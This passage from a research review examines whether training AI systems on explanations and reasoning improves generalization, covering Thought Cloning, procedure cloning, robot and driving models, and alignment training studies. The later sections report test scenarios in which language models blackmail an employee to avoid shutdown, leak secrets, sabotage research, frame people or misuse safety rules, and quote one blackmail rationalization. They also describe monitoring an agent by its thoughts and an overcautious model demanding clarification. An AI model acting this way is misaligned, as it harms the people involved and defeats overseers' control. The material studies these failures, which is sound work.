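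For imperfect data, Altabaa and colleagues therefore use a different measure, namely how much worse the unacceptable rules do than the best rule on explanations and answers together. In their bound, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of this measure, so halving the measure quadruples the number. They also show that random mistakes in the explanations can make rules harder to tell apart. These results are about simple learning methods and don't settle how language models respond to training on corrupted reasoning.

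Correct explanations can also be hard to learn from if they come from people who think differently. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) study experts who always reach the same answer by different steps. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning can become computationally infeasible even when there are only two experts and each explanation is labeled with its author. A learner can copy each expert on the kinds of cases that expert explained, but may be unable to tell which expert's method to use on a new case.

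The difficulty comes from how the explanations were collected. If the learner can choose which expert to ask about which cases, there is again an efficient method. A hospital whose day and night nurses see different kinds of patients could avoid part of the problem by having one nurse explain a random sample of cases from both shifts.

### What happens with new kinds of patients?

Altabaa and colleagues extend their definition to cases where the training and test populations differ. An unacceptable rule is now one that makes too many errors on the test population, but the learner still has to eliminate it using examples from the training population. The bound keeps the same form.

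In the automaton example, the list of states can show how the machine responds to each symbol in each state it can reach. A learner that knows this can predict the machine's answer for any string, even one much longer than the training strings. The researchers calculated the information for training strings of five symbols, and it stayed fairly high even for longer test strings.

Explanations could help more here than on familiar cases. Consider again a new disease that makes people look very ill without a fever. Suppose one rule keeps every patient with a high fever and another keeps every patient who looks seriously ill, and in the hospital's records these were always the same patients. Decisions alone then give information of $-\ln(1)$, which is zero, so the bound gives no number of past decisions that would be enough.

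If the nurse's notes comment on how patients look, and a nurse following the fever rule would have written something different for 20% of patients, the information for this pair is about 0.22. If no other rule is harder to eliminate, about 62 explained decisions would be enough for a million candidate rules. This assumes that the nurse would apply the same rule to the new disease, which may not be true, since the nurse has never seen it.

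But if the notes cite only temperature, the two rules match on every explanation as well as every decision, so the notes again provide no information. On familiar patients, omitting the deciding factor meant the learner needed many more examples. With the new disease, the learner could not work out which rule the nurse was using even from an unlimited number of these notes.

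## Do agents trained on thoughts as well as actions cope better with unfamiliar tasks?

In theory, explanations can help a learner with new cases if they reveal which rule the expert is using. Several research groups tested this in simulated worlds in 2022 and 2023, and agents trained on reasoning usually did better on unfamiliar tasks. But most of the experts in these tests were computer programs, so researchers could record their reasoning directly. Later experiments with robots and cars have also mostly favored training on reasoning, though the gains are less reliable. There is much less evidence about training on thoughts that people have written down, and some of it is discouraging.

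### How Thought Cloning works

In Thought Cloning, Hu and Clune trained an agent to write a thought before every action. They tested it in BabyAI, a simulated grid of 27 by 27 squares with nine rooms. The agent gets a mission, such as "put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key," which can take hundreds of steps. It sees only the 7 by 7 squares in front of it and can't see through walls or closed doors, so it has to explore.

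At each step, one component of the agent writes a thought, such as "open red door to explore," and a second component uses that thought to choose a move. The agent can turn, step forward, pick something up, put it down, or open or close a door. Training uses Hu and Clune's objective from the first section, which scores both the thoughts and the moves.

The expert is a program that comes with BabyAI and can solve any mission. It keeps track of its current goals, and Hu and Clune used fixed rules to turn these into sentences. This gave them a million runs with a thought attached to every action, without paying people to write explanations. They also inserted some random thoughts and actions to make the data more realistic.

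They then compared Thought Cloning with ordinary behavioral cloning on new missions of the same general kind.

| Agent | Adjustable numbers | Training runs | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 20.6 million | 1 million | 91.2% |
| Behavioral cloning, larger model | 83.9 million | 1 million | 91.9% |
| Behavioral cloning, larger model, more data | 83.9 million | 2 million | 92.7% |
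| Thought Cloning's design, trained only on actions | 82.5 million | 1 million | 65.5% |
| Thought Cloning | 82.5 million | 1 million, with thoughts | 96.2% |

The 65.5% figure overstates the benefit of thoughts. That agent had a component for writing thoughts but no thoughts to learn from, and it did much worse than a plain clone of about the same size. The larger plain clones are a fairer comparison. Even with twice as many runs, the best of them failed 7.3% of missions, compared with 3.8% for Thought Cloning.

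Adding language doesn't always help, though. Hu and Clune cite another group's similar system, which was trained on actions and written plans in BabyAI. It completed 85.2% of missions, fewer than ordinary behavioral cloning did in Hu and Clune's own experiments.

### Longer and more complicated missions

Hu and Clune made missions less familiar by requiring more steps or combining more tasks. The average training mission took about 84 steps, and they counted anything over 175 as unfamiliar. They also gave each mission a complexity score, with one point for each simple task or rule about the order of tasks and two points for putting one object next to another. The training average was 2.7, and they counted a score of 4 or more as unfamiliar.

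Thought Cloning did better than behavioral cloning at every level of difficulty, and its lead grew as the missions became less familiar. It also generally adapted better when both agents received some extra training on the harder missions.

In another test, the expert program supplied the thoughts and the trained agent chose only the actions. The agent then performed almost perfectly at nearly every level of difficulty, including the hardest. So the component that chooses actions could carry out good plans even in very long missions, and most of the agent's failures came from the thoughts it wrote for itself.

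This is good evidence that training on thoughts helps an agent combine familiar skills in longer sequences. But the test missions introduced no new kinds of objects, doors or tasks. The hardest ones, with more than 425 steps or a complexity score of 9, were rare in training, but by Hu and Clune's estimates, a million training runs could still include dozens of each.

### Learning to recover from a wrong thought

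An early version of Thought Cloning did well in training but often failed in tests. In one run, the agent wrongly decided at step 53 to pick up a blue box. It kept trying until it ran out of time at step 2,880.

Hu and Clune found the cause by reading the agent's thoughts. Throughout training, the component that chose actions had received the expert's thoughts, which were always correct, so the agent had never learned to give up a wrong one. The racing program that kept falling off the track had a similar gap in its training. With explanation imitation, errors can therefore compound in the agent's thoughts as well as its actions.

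Switching abruptly to the agent's own thoughts partway through training didn't work either. The agent began to write nonsense such as "pickup door door." Training worked when it started with the expert's thoughts and gradually replaced them with the agent's own. The final agent still made mistakes, but it could abandon a bad plan and try something else.

This is a reason for a hospital to keep the nurse's false starts in the training data. A nurse thinking aloud might say "probably just indigestion, no, wait." Someone writing a justification afterwards would probably leave out the false start, and the system would learn only from reasoning that was right the first time.

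### Stopping an agent by reading its thoughts

Hu and Clune also tested whether an overseer could use the thoughts to prevent unwanted actions. They tried three rules: the agent must not touch anything red, must not pick up a ball, or must not pick up the object its mission named. They stopped the agent whenever its thoughts showed that it planned a forbidden action. This prevented almost all violations, including those of the third rule, which contradicted the agent's training.

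The method needs no retraining, so an overseer can add a new rule after the agent is trained. It worked because the agent announced nearly every action other than moving around, even on unfamiliar missions.

The test was easy in some respects. The agent had learned from sentences generated by fixed rules, which typically named both an action and an object, so its plans were easy to check. It also had no reason to hide what it was about to do. A nurse's thoughts are harder to screen, because a thought like "don't like that color" doesn't mention an action. In other systems, thoughts and actions may come from separate mechanisms, and reading the thoughts would then be a poor way to predict the actions.

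### Copying a search through a maze

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained agents to imitate an expert program's calculations a year before Thought Cloning, in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*. In one test, the expert searched outward from its position in a maze until it reached the goal, then traced the route back to find the best first move. The researchers saved a picture of the search after each stage. Their agent learned to produce these pictures in sequence and to read its move from the last one.

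This agent reached the goal every time in larger mazes it had never seen, while a behavioral clone never did. The clone had enough capacity to learn the task, since it had succeeded almost every time in the mazes it trained on. But it had learned routes through those particular mazes instead of learning how to search, as the other agent had.

The researchers also trained a clone to predict the pictures as an extra exercise, without using them to choose its move. This clone had the same information as the successful agent, but the extra training helped only in the smaller mazes. In the larger ones, the agent had to act on the reasoning as well as learn to produce it.

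The gain was smaller in a simulated task where two robot arms sweep particles into bowls. Here the "procedure" was the location the expert was aiming for, either the center of the pile or one of the bowls. An agent that predicted this location before moving scored 83.9%, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that a location reveals much less about the expert's method than a complete record of a search does. This would follow from the theory in the previous section, since a more revealing explanation rules out more wrong rules.

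Yang and colleagues trained an agent to imitate an expert that played small video games by simulating many possible futures. The agent learned to predict the expert's goal and then to work backwards from it to predict the moves leading there. They then made the games harder or partly random. The agent did better than the behavioral clones in every game, and it coped with conditions where the expert's own search performed poorly.

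However, writing out a procedure takes extra computation, and someone has to decide how to record it. That was fairly easy for a maze search but would be much harder for a nurse, who has no list of intermediate results to save.

### When the explanation decides which cue counts

Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested whether explanations could resolve the kind of ambiguity that arose with the brake light and the pedestrian. In *Tell me why!* (2022), an agent had to pick the odd one out from a group of objects. During training, the correct object differed from the others in several ways, such as color, shape and texture, so the agent couldn't tell from its rewards which feature mattered.

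The agent also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one of the features. In the test, a different object stood out for each feature, and the agent tended to choose the one that stood out for the feature its explanations had mentioned. This agent learned from rewards, but *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that explanations could also help agents that learned by imitation to generalize correctly, even when the cues in their training data always occurred together.

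Predicting the explanations was enough here, but predicting the search was not in the larger mazes. Perhaps that is because an agent only has to learn once that color matters, while it has to search each new maze from the beginning.

These results support a central hope for explanation imitation, that a stated reason can determine how a system behaves when the actions are consistent with several reasons. But a wrong explanation could also teach the system the wrong rule. Color, shape and texture fit the training data equally well, so the agent could not have noticed if an explanation named the wrong one. Similarly, a nurse who reacts to a patient's color but sincerely cites the pulse could teach a system to rely on the pulse.

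### Robots and cars, with and without reasoning

More recent work applies the same idea to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. *DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a robot model with the same design, one with written reasoning and one without. Both first imitated demonstrations and then practiced with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for completing tasks. The version with reasoning succeeded in 97.0% of simulated tasks, and the other in 93.8%.

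The difference was larger on long tasks, and much of it came from imitation. Before any reinforcement learning, the version with reasoning completed 94.2% of the long tasks and the version without it completed 87.8%.

Reasoning learned by imitation did not help with every kind of unfamiliar situation, though. When the researchers changed the limits on the robot's joints, the success rate fell by 32.0 percentage points for the model that had only imitated reasoning and by 31.6 for the model it was built from, which doesn't reason. After reinforcement learning, the drop was 24.4 points, or 27.7 when the researchers hid the reasoning from the part of the model that chose movements. Yin and colleagues conclude that imitation alone had taught the model to write reasoning like the examples, but not to use it to adapt.

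The result was different in tests that changed what the robot saw or heard, such as the camera angle, the lighting or the wording of instructions. The version trained only by imitation succeeded in 79.1% of these tests, compared with 61.6% for the model it was built from, and adding reinforcement learning didn't improve on this. The new model also produced its movements in a different way, so the reasoning may not account for all of the improvement. But it makes sense that a written plan to pick up a bowl would still be useful under different lighting, but wouldn't cover what to do when a joint can't bend as far as usual.

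How a system combines reasoning with movement also affects its performance. When Yin and colleagues had the original robot model generate its reasoning and movements in a single stream, its success rate fell from 85.5% to 81.3% and it ran four times slower.

Other robot studies support the finding that reasoning helps most on long tasks. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) trained a two-armed robot to alternate between written reasoning and predicted images of what would happen next. The full version and versions with parts of this reasoning removed all succeeded 90% of the time at hanging up a cup. On long tasks such as making breakfast, the full version outperformed versions with only text or only images by 25 to 40 percentage points.

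In driving, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) compared a model that reasons before planning its path with one that only plans. The reasoning model's planning error was 4.8% lower in ordinary scenes and 12% lower in difficult ones. In simulation, it left the road in 11% of tests, versus 17% for the other model. *nuReasoning* (2026), a collection of rare driving situations with written reasoning, also found that training on the reasoning improved planning.

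*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested existing models on unusual situations such as accidents and road closures. Three of the four reasoning models drove better than the three models without reasoning, but the fourth did worse than two of them. The models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning from individual models, some drove worse and others better.

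Part of the reason may be that the models' driving often did not follow the actions they had written down. Depending on the model, the two disagreed in 50% to 97% of situations. When they disagreed, the written actions were usually better, and the driving typically improved when Wagner and colleagues had a simple program carry them out. These models seem to have learned something useful about unusual situations that they did not fully apply when driving.

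### Whose thoughts were they?

None of the simulated experts had tacit knowledge that its explanations left out. The BabyAI program opened a door because its goal required it, and the sentence in the training data described that goal. The maze program's pictures recorded the search that chose its move. Human experts can't explain their decisions so completely. In the surgical studies, even outstanding teachers described fewer than half of the critical decisions. These experiments therefore show what an agent can gain from nearly perfect explanations, but they don't show what it would gain from the explanations of a human expert such as a nurse.

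The newer robot and driving systems have a different problem, because the reasoning often doesn't come from whoever performed the task. Yin and colleagues gave a general-purpose AI model images from moments when the robot's gripper opened or closed and had it write suitable reasoning. A smaller model then filled in the moments between. The reasoning may be sensible, but it is another system's interpretation of the demonstration. Anything that a person guiding the robot noticed but never mentioned could appear in it only as a guess.

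*Alpamayo-R1* describes typical faults in earlier collections of driving explanations. Some explanations give vague advice to "be cautious" or cite irrelevant details such as sunny weather. Others refer to events that hadn't happened yet, because the annotator had watched the whole video. For example, an annotator might write that a driver braked for a pedestrian who only appeared three seconds later. NVIDIA's team responded with a more structured format that links each decision to evidence visible at the time, combining automatic labeling with human work.

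Structure seems to help robots as well. *Guide, Think, Act* (2026) found that free-form reasoning worked less well than separate fields for the task, the location of relevant objects and the intended motion. This is a practical problem for think-aloud records, which have very little structure. A hospital could sort a nurse's remarks into fields afterwards, but the most useful remarks might not fit any of them.

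### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, announced the Visible Thoughts Project, an attempt to collect people's thoughts on a large scale. MIRI wanted to test whether language models become easier to understand, and perhaps more capable, if they learn to produce visible thoughts.

MIRI asked writers for interactive stories in the style of a role-playing game, where a "dungeon master" describes a scene, a player says what their character does, and the dungeon master continues the story. The writers also had to write down what the dungeon master was thinking, which the player wouldn't see. In MIRI's example, the player hears a shout at a magical academy. In the dungeon master's thoughts, the shout comes from a student called Morven, who has found a zombie, and the player's roommate recognizes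 Morven's voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The roommate then says he hopes Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire.

MIRI planned to train a model in two modes, much like Thought Cloning's two components. In one mode, the model would write thoughts based on the story so far, and in the other it would use a thought to write the next passage. If this worked, an observer could predict the story from the thoughts, and changing a thought would change the story in a controllable way.

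MIRI wanted the thoughts to help create the story, not to explain it afterwards. It asked writers to put most of the thoughts before the passage they led to, and to include the questions, constraints and possibilities the dungeon master was considering. But a writer could still think of a good line first and then invent thoughts that led to it.

MIRI budgeted $1.2 million, offering $20,000 for each of the first 10 stories and $1 million in total for the next 100. It estimated that one story of 1,000 steps would contain about 300,000 words, mostly thoughts, and take a skilled author two months. At that rate, 100 stories would take about 20 years of authors' time. Hu and Clune's program automatically produced a million much simpler examples.

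The project never reached that scale. MIRI stopped recruiting writers in October 2023, and MIRI's *May 2024 newsletter* (2024) announced that the project was shutting down. The main project page gives the closing date as May 31, 2024. The page for writers gives it as May 31, 2023, but the year is almost certainly a mistake, because that notice appears after the one from October 2023.

MIRI hoped to create a new kind of training data and find someone who could build an organization to produce it. According to the newsletter, "neither hope played out," and the field had moved on. The announcement mentions no completed dataset or trained model. The project is therefore useful evidence about how hard it is to collect human thoughts, but not about how well models learn from them.

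Even a successful project would not have solved the problem of tacit knowledge. MIRI chose storytelling partly because authors seemed relatively able to write down how they do it. Triage nurses and surgeons may find it much harder to write down how they do their work.

### Why correct human reasoning can teach a model less

People have already written many worked solutions to math and programming problems, so researchers can test human reasoning as training data in these fields without commissioning it. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on three kinds of solutions: those that people had written and checked, those from a larger model that reached the right answer, and those from the larger model that reached a wrong one.

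The table shows the percentage of new problems each model solved after training. The last column is for human solutions that the larger model had paraphrased.

| Model and test | Human-written | Model-written, right answer | Model-written, wrong answer | Human-written, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, competition math | 17% | 23% | 19% | 20% |
| Gemma 9B, competition math | 30% | 34% | 32% | 37% |
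| Gemma 2B, programming | 22% | 29% | 26% | 28% |
| Llama 8B, programming | 40% | 49% | 43% | 45% |
| Qwen 1.5B, programming | 28% | 47% | 45% | 46% |

In every row, the model learned least from the original human solutions, less even than from solutions with wrong answers. The gap was larger on grade-school math. Llama 8B solved 39% of those problems after training on human solutions, compared with 58% and 59% after training on the two kinds of model-written solutions.

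Chandra and colleagues propose that the human solutions were too different from the text the model already tends to write. At the start of training, Gemma 2B's average prediction error was 0.86 on the human math solutions and 0.57 on the model-written ones that reached the right answer. When a solution's wording is unfamiliar, the model may spend much of its training learning the style instead of the mathematics.

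The paraphrases were meant to test this. The researchers told the larger model to keep the solutions correct and add no new details, and the smaller models learned more from the paraphrases than from the originals. However, the paraphrases were only slightly easier to predict, with about 3% lower perplexity, a standard measure of how hard text is to predict. The larger model may also have made the steps clearer or more explicit, which could help for reasons largely unrelated to familiarity.

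Solutions with wrong answers were useful partly because much of their reasoning was sound. The researchers examined ten of them, and six contained only minor mistakes. Of ten solutions with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed. In one of these, the larger model counted some combinations more than once but still reached the correct total.

Correct reasoning still matters. Another experiment mixed good model-written math solutions with deliberately nonsensical ones. Gemma 2B solved 23% of the test problems after training on only the good solutions, 18% when a quarter of the solutions were nonsense, and 8% when all of them were. The model found the nonsense about as easy to predict as the good solutions, so a familiar style did not make up for bad reasoning.

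These results come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, and larger models may cope better with unfamiliar writing. The human solutions were also finished write-ups rather than records of people thinking aloud, so they probably leave out steps that a competent reader could fill in but a small model could not. A think-aloud record would include more of those steps, but its unfinished sentences and changes of mind might be even less familiar to the model.

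The tests also involved problems that a larger model could often solve by itself. The model's reasoning could replace a person's because the person knew little that the model didn't. But imitating explanations is most valuable when an expert has judgment that the model lacks.

A hospital might have a language model rewrite its nurses' remarks so that a new system could learn from them more easily. But the model might turn "don't like that color" into "the patient's pallor suggests poor circulation," when the nurse may never have thought about circulation and the color may not have been pallor. It would help to tell the model to add nothing, and to have the nurse check the rewrites while they still remember the patient.

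## Does teaching a language model the reasons improve its conduct in new situations?

When a hospital has a language model reword a nurse's remarks, the judgment still comes from the nurse. AI companies often work without such an expert. They write a document describing how their model should behave, then have a language model turn it into example conversations that include the reasons for the behavior. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that examples with fuller ethical reasoning worked much better than examples of good behavior alone. Other teams have since tested related methods, with mixed results.

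### Good examples, with and without the reasons

Anthropic tests its models on fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email reads that an employee called Kyle is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or try blackmail. Two other tests give it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged across the three tests.

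In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the model's misbehavior to a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools such as email. They think that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned from internet text and treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

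The researchers first tried training on good behavior in very similar dilemmas. They had Claude respond to invented scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did nothing wrong. Training on these lowered the misbehavior rate only to 15%.

Next, the researchers changed how they produced the responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt, the standing directions a model receives before a conversation. In the most effective version, they told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI, to work openly within society's rules and to leave final decisions to people. They again kept only the transcripts with good behavior, and removed the instruction before training. Claude was more likely to discuss its ethics and values in the new responses, and training on these lowered the misbehavior rate to about 3%.

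The model makes the right choice in both sets of transcripts, so this is one of the closest available comparisons between imitating a language model's actions and imitating its explanations.

The team then tried examples that looked much less like the tests. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks Claude for advice, so Claude has no shutdown to avoid and only has to answer. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

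| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, filtered for good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples matched the test score of the largest set of test-like examples with about a twenty-eighth of the text. They also did better on a separate automated audit that looks for many kinds of misbehavior. The audit result matters more than the test score, because a model can learn to pass a test by practicing on similar questions. Anthropic had seen this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that it trained on test-like dilemmas. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training,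 it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods.

### One rewrite made most of the difference

To write each advice example, Claude started from a section of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. It invented a scenario, then wrote and revised the user's question. It was then told to follow the constitution as it drafted an answer. Finally, it reread the whole conversation alongside the section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

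Kutasov and colleagues left out individual steps to see which ones mattered. Without the revision of the question, the misbehavior rate was 2%, which was within the margin of error of the result for the full process. Without the final rewrite, the rate was 19%, so the advice examples had almost no effect, even though Claude had been instructed to follow the constitution when it wrote the first drafts.

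In one published example, a cybersecurity architect at a power company asks how much of the grid an automatic defense should be allowed to affect without human approval. The current limit is 10%, and recent attacks have moved faster than the staff could approve a response. In its finished answer, Claude declines to pick a number, because the choice depends on details of the grid that it doesn't know and should involve the company's operations staff and executives. It suggests finding out why an earlier automatic response cut power to 47,000 customers, and giving automatic systems more freedom to take actions that are easy to reverse.

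### What changed besides the reasons?

In these experiments, "reasoning" means the explanation in the response, which the user can read. The researchers had switched off Claude's extended thinking, the text a model can write for itself before answering, so they trained on explanations written for the user. Whether such explanations show why the model acted as it did is a separate question.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the reasons. The answer to the cybersecurity architect gives reasons, but it also shows good conduct, because Claude leaves an important decision to the people responsible for it. Rewriting an answer to fit the constitution can change the advice as well as the explanation. Kutasov and colleagues report no comparison in which the advice stays the same and only the reasons change.

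The test-like dilemmas come closer to such a comparison, but the better responses came from a model instructed to be open, follow the rules and defer to people. Training on those responses after deleting the instruction may teach the model to act as if it always had that instruction, and the explanations could be a by-product.

The plainer transcripts also contained some reasons. In one of them, Claude refuses to sabotage a rival AI because doing so would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks. The experiment therefore compared a smaller amount of ethical reasoning with a larger amount, which makes the drop from 15% to 3% more striking but harder to attribute to any one feature of the text. The researchers ruled out differences in dataset size as the explanation, because the results were similar when they cut every dataset to exactly 8,000 transcripts.

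Some of their other results show that behavior can improve without new reasons. In one experiment, they took ordinary chats containing harmful requests and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model didn't need. The requests stayed the same, but the model's behavior in the dilemmas improved faster during training. The advice examples also cover a wide range of situations, so some of their benefit may come from that variety.

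A model can also reason its way into bad behavior. In one transcript from before the new training, the model writes that using Kyle's affair might count as blackmail, calls this an ethical gray area and goes ahead because shutdown would stop it from serving American interests. After training on the advice examples, a model in the same situation lists five options, rejects blackmail as manipulative and concludes that the company has the right to replace it. Both models gave reasons, so the quality of the reasons must matter too.

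A cleaner experiment would train three models on the same decisions, one with sound reasons, one with irrelevant reasons and one with no reasons. Chandra and colleagues did something similar with nonsensical math solutions, but nobody seems to have tried this for ethical behavior.

### The same cheese, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) kept the examples identical and changed only the reasons. Their method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning on example conversations. In this stage, the model trains on invented documents that discuss its model spec. A model spec is a developer's written description of how the model should behave, such as Claude's constitution.

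The researchers demonstrated the method with example conversations that expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. A model that learned from these might conclude that it likes affordable things, that it likes American things, or only that it likes cream cheese. The researchers trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by a fondness for American culture. They then trained both copies on the same conversations.

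The first copy then preferred more affordable art, clothing and transportation. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. None of these subjects had come up in the cheese conversations. Copies trained only on the documents showed weaker versions of these values, so the conversations also contributed to them.

This is the language-model version of the odd-one-out experiments, in which explanations determined whether an agent chose by color or by shape. It also avoids the main difficulty with *Teaching Claude Why*, because the two copies saw the same demonstrations. But unlike in explanation imitation, the reasons were not attached to individual decisions. The training was more like having new nurses read about why the hospital keeps feverish patients before they look at its records, which makes one interpretation of the records more plausible than the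 others.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem, self-preservation. Their spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The models trained first on documents about this spec, then on short conversations that followed it. In the test, each model managed a company's email. The emails indicated that the model might be replaced, and it could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee.

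| Training | Misbehavior, Qwen2.5-32B | Misbehavior, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning (based on deliberative alignment) | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Models that trained first on the documents and then on conversations without written reasoning did better than models that trained only on conversations with written reasoning. This may be useful to developers who would rather not train directly on a model's chain of thought, since that could make it less informative to an overseer.

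The advantage of first training on documents that explain the spec shrinks with enough conversations, at least on one model. The researchers varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Models trained on the documents did better at every size, and on Qwen2.5-32B they needed about a fortieth as many conversations to get the same result, not counting the documents. On Qwen3-32B, training on enough conversations with written reasoning worked about as well without the documents. Both methods brought misbehavior close to zero, so the test could no longer distinguish them, though a harder one might. The result suggests that explaining the spec first helps most when good examples are scarce.

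### Are reasons better than more rules?

Li and colleagues tried two ways to improve a list of rules that works badly, explaining the rules and adding more of them. They wrote a spec with five rules and no explanations, a second that added the reasons for each rule, and a third that split each rule into many sub-rules. The second and third were the same length, and the researchers used the same amount of training text for all three.

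Both additions reduced misbehavior. They differed most clearly on errors in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify something harmful. For example, a hospital's AI system might cite a rule against overcrowding to send home a patient who needed a bed.

| Spec | Misused rules, Qwen2.5 | Misused rules, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with many sub-rules | 12% | 2% |
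| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Teaching the system the reason for a rule makes this kind of misuse harder, whereas adding a sub-rule blocks only the misuses its author thought of. If the system has learned that the overcrowding rule exists to protect patients, it can't easily use the rule to justify endangering one.

This is the most direct evidence that an explanation can help a model apply a rule in an unfamiliar situation, but it comes from only two models of the same family on one kind of dilemma. Sub-rules also helped, so the evidence doesn't support replacing clear rules with general appeals to good values.

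### Repeating the experiments elsewhere

A team at Google DeepMind adapted both methods to a version of Gemini 3 Flash in 2026. The team wrote a short list of good traits and had a stronger Gemini model turn the list into documents and into conversations, many about difficult advice. It then ran four tests that differed from this training. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get the model to endorse a delusion. In another, an AI auditor tried for five conversation turns to make the model violate one of its traits.

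Training on the conversations helped on all four tests, though sometimes only mildly, and training on the documents helped on most. This is encouraging because it shows that the general approach works at a second company and on a different model. But the team didn't compare examples with and without reasons, so it didn't test whether the reasons made the difference.

The team also needed many weeks to get any benefit from the documents. Some early models could list the desired traits when asked but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Others lost basic abilities, which can make a model look safer than it is. For example, a model that can no longer use email can't send a blackmail message, so the researchers had to separate such cases from real refusals.

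Examples can also teach habits that nobody intended. The team wrote examples to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and each one looked sensible on its own. But the trained model asked for clarification even when someone wanted to know what 1+1 was, because too few of the examples showed requests that were already clear. A hospital that collected a nurse's explanations only for worrying patients could similarly end up with a system that flags every patient as worrying.

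The earliest of these studies found much less benefit. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that make good choices in fictional scenarios, and another on the same number about AIs that make bad ones. A third model received neither set. The researchers then trained all three models on math, coding and other reasoning tasks.

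On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the models scored in the expected order. On more realistic tests, the difference mostly disappeared. The model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad ones behaved about equally well in most of the chat tests, and both did at least as well as the model that had seen neither. On a benchmark of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good ones. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

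OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped just by drawing the model's attention to alignment, however the AIs in them behaved. That can't explain the cheese result, where two sets of documents led to different values. OpenAI's study also differed in that its documents did not describe the model's own spec and were not followed by example conversations applying their lessons. Li and colleagues found that documents alone worked far less well than documents followed by examples.

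### When 2% of the examples disagree

Real training data contain mistakes, so *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how much disagreement the method can tolerate. The experiment used an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One model trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter for sharing work fairly. Another trained on documents about clerks who maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. Both then trained on 8,192 example assignments in which the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest.

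As in the cheese experiment, the documents determined how each model behaved when the two motives conflicted. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive.

| Motive in the documents | Followed it after uniformly ambiguous examples | Followed it after 2% favored the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Fair charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

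The documents for each motive totaled 190 million tokens, but a few dozen pages of contrary examples largely undid their effect. The model that now followed the charter 13% of the time could still correctly describe its clauses in conversation, and endorsed it about as often as the model that followed it 90% of the time. An overseer who only asked the models about their values would have found little difference between them.

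Given the training data, the switch was reasonable. With the 164 new examples, the profit motive fit every assignment and the charter fit only 98% of them. The result is worrying if those examples are mistakes, since a large dataset will always contain a few. A nurse's random mistakes might do less harm than the examples in this experiment, because they wouldn't all fit the same rival motive. But if the nurse sent patients home whenever the ward was full, a few such cases could teach a system to prioritize free beds over patients' needs, whatever it had read about why nurses keep patients in the hospital.

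Another test more directly examined the main hope for teaching reasons, that a model can extend them to behavior nobody has demonstrated. The charter had seven clauses, and the example assignments illustrated only five. The model GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time after training on the charter documents and 19% without that training. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Part of this improvement came from documents that showed clerks applying the two clauses. The improvement shrank when the researchers replaced those documents with general descriptions of clerks who followed the clauses.

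The effect was even weaker with "Python 4," an invented programming language with rules such as ending each line with two semicolons. After training on examples of some of the rules, models became less likely to follow the rest.

These tests may understate how much reasons help. The charter settles ties by comparing how many voyages each crew has had, then how long it has waited, and eventually its rank in a registry. Nobody could work out that order just from understanding that the charter is meant to be fair, and there is no ethical reason for double semicolons. Li and colleagues, by contrast, tested rules that made sense once a model had learned their purpose. So the results of Baines and colleagues show that describing a rule is a poor substitute for demonstrating it, but they are weaker evidence about whether an explained principle carries over to new cases. The team also points out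 that it usually ran each experiment only once, and that AI companies may have better methods than the ones they publish.

### Does the effect survive further training?

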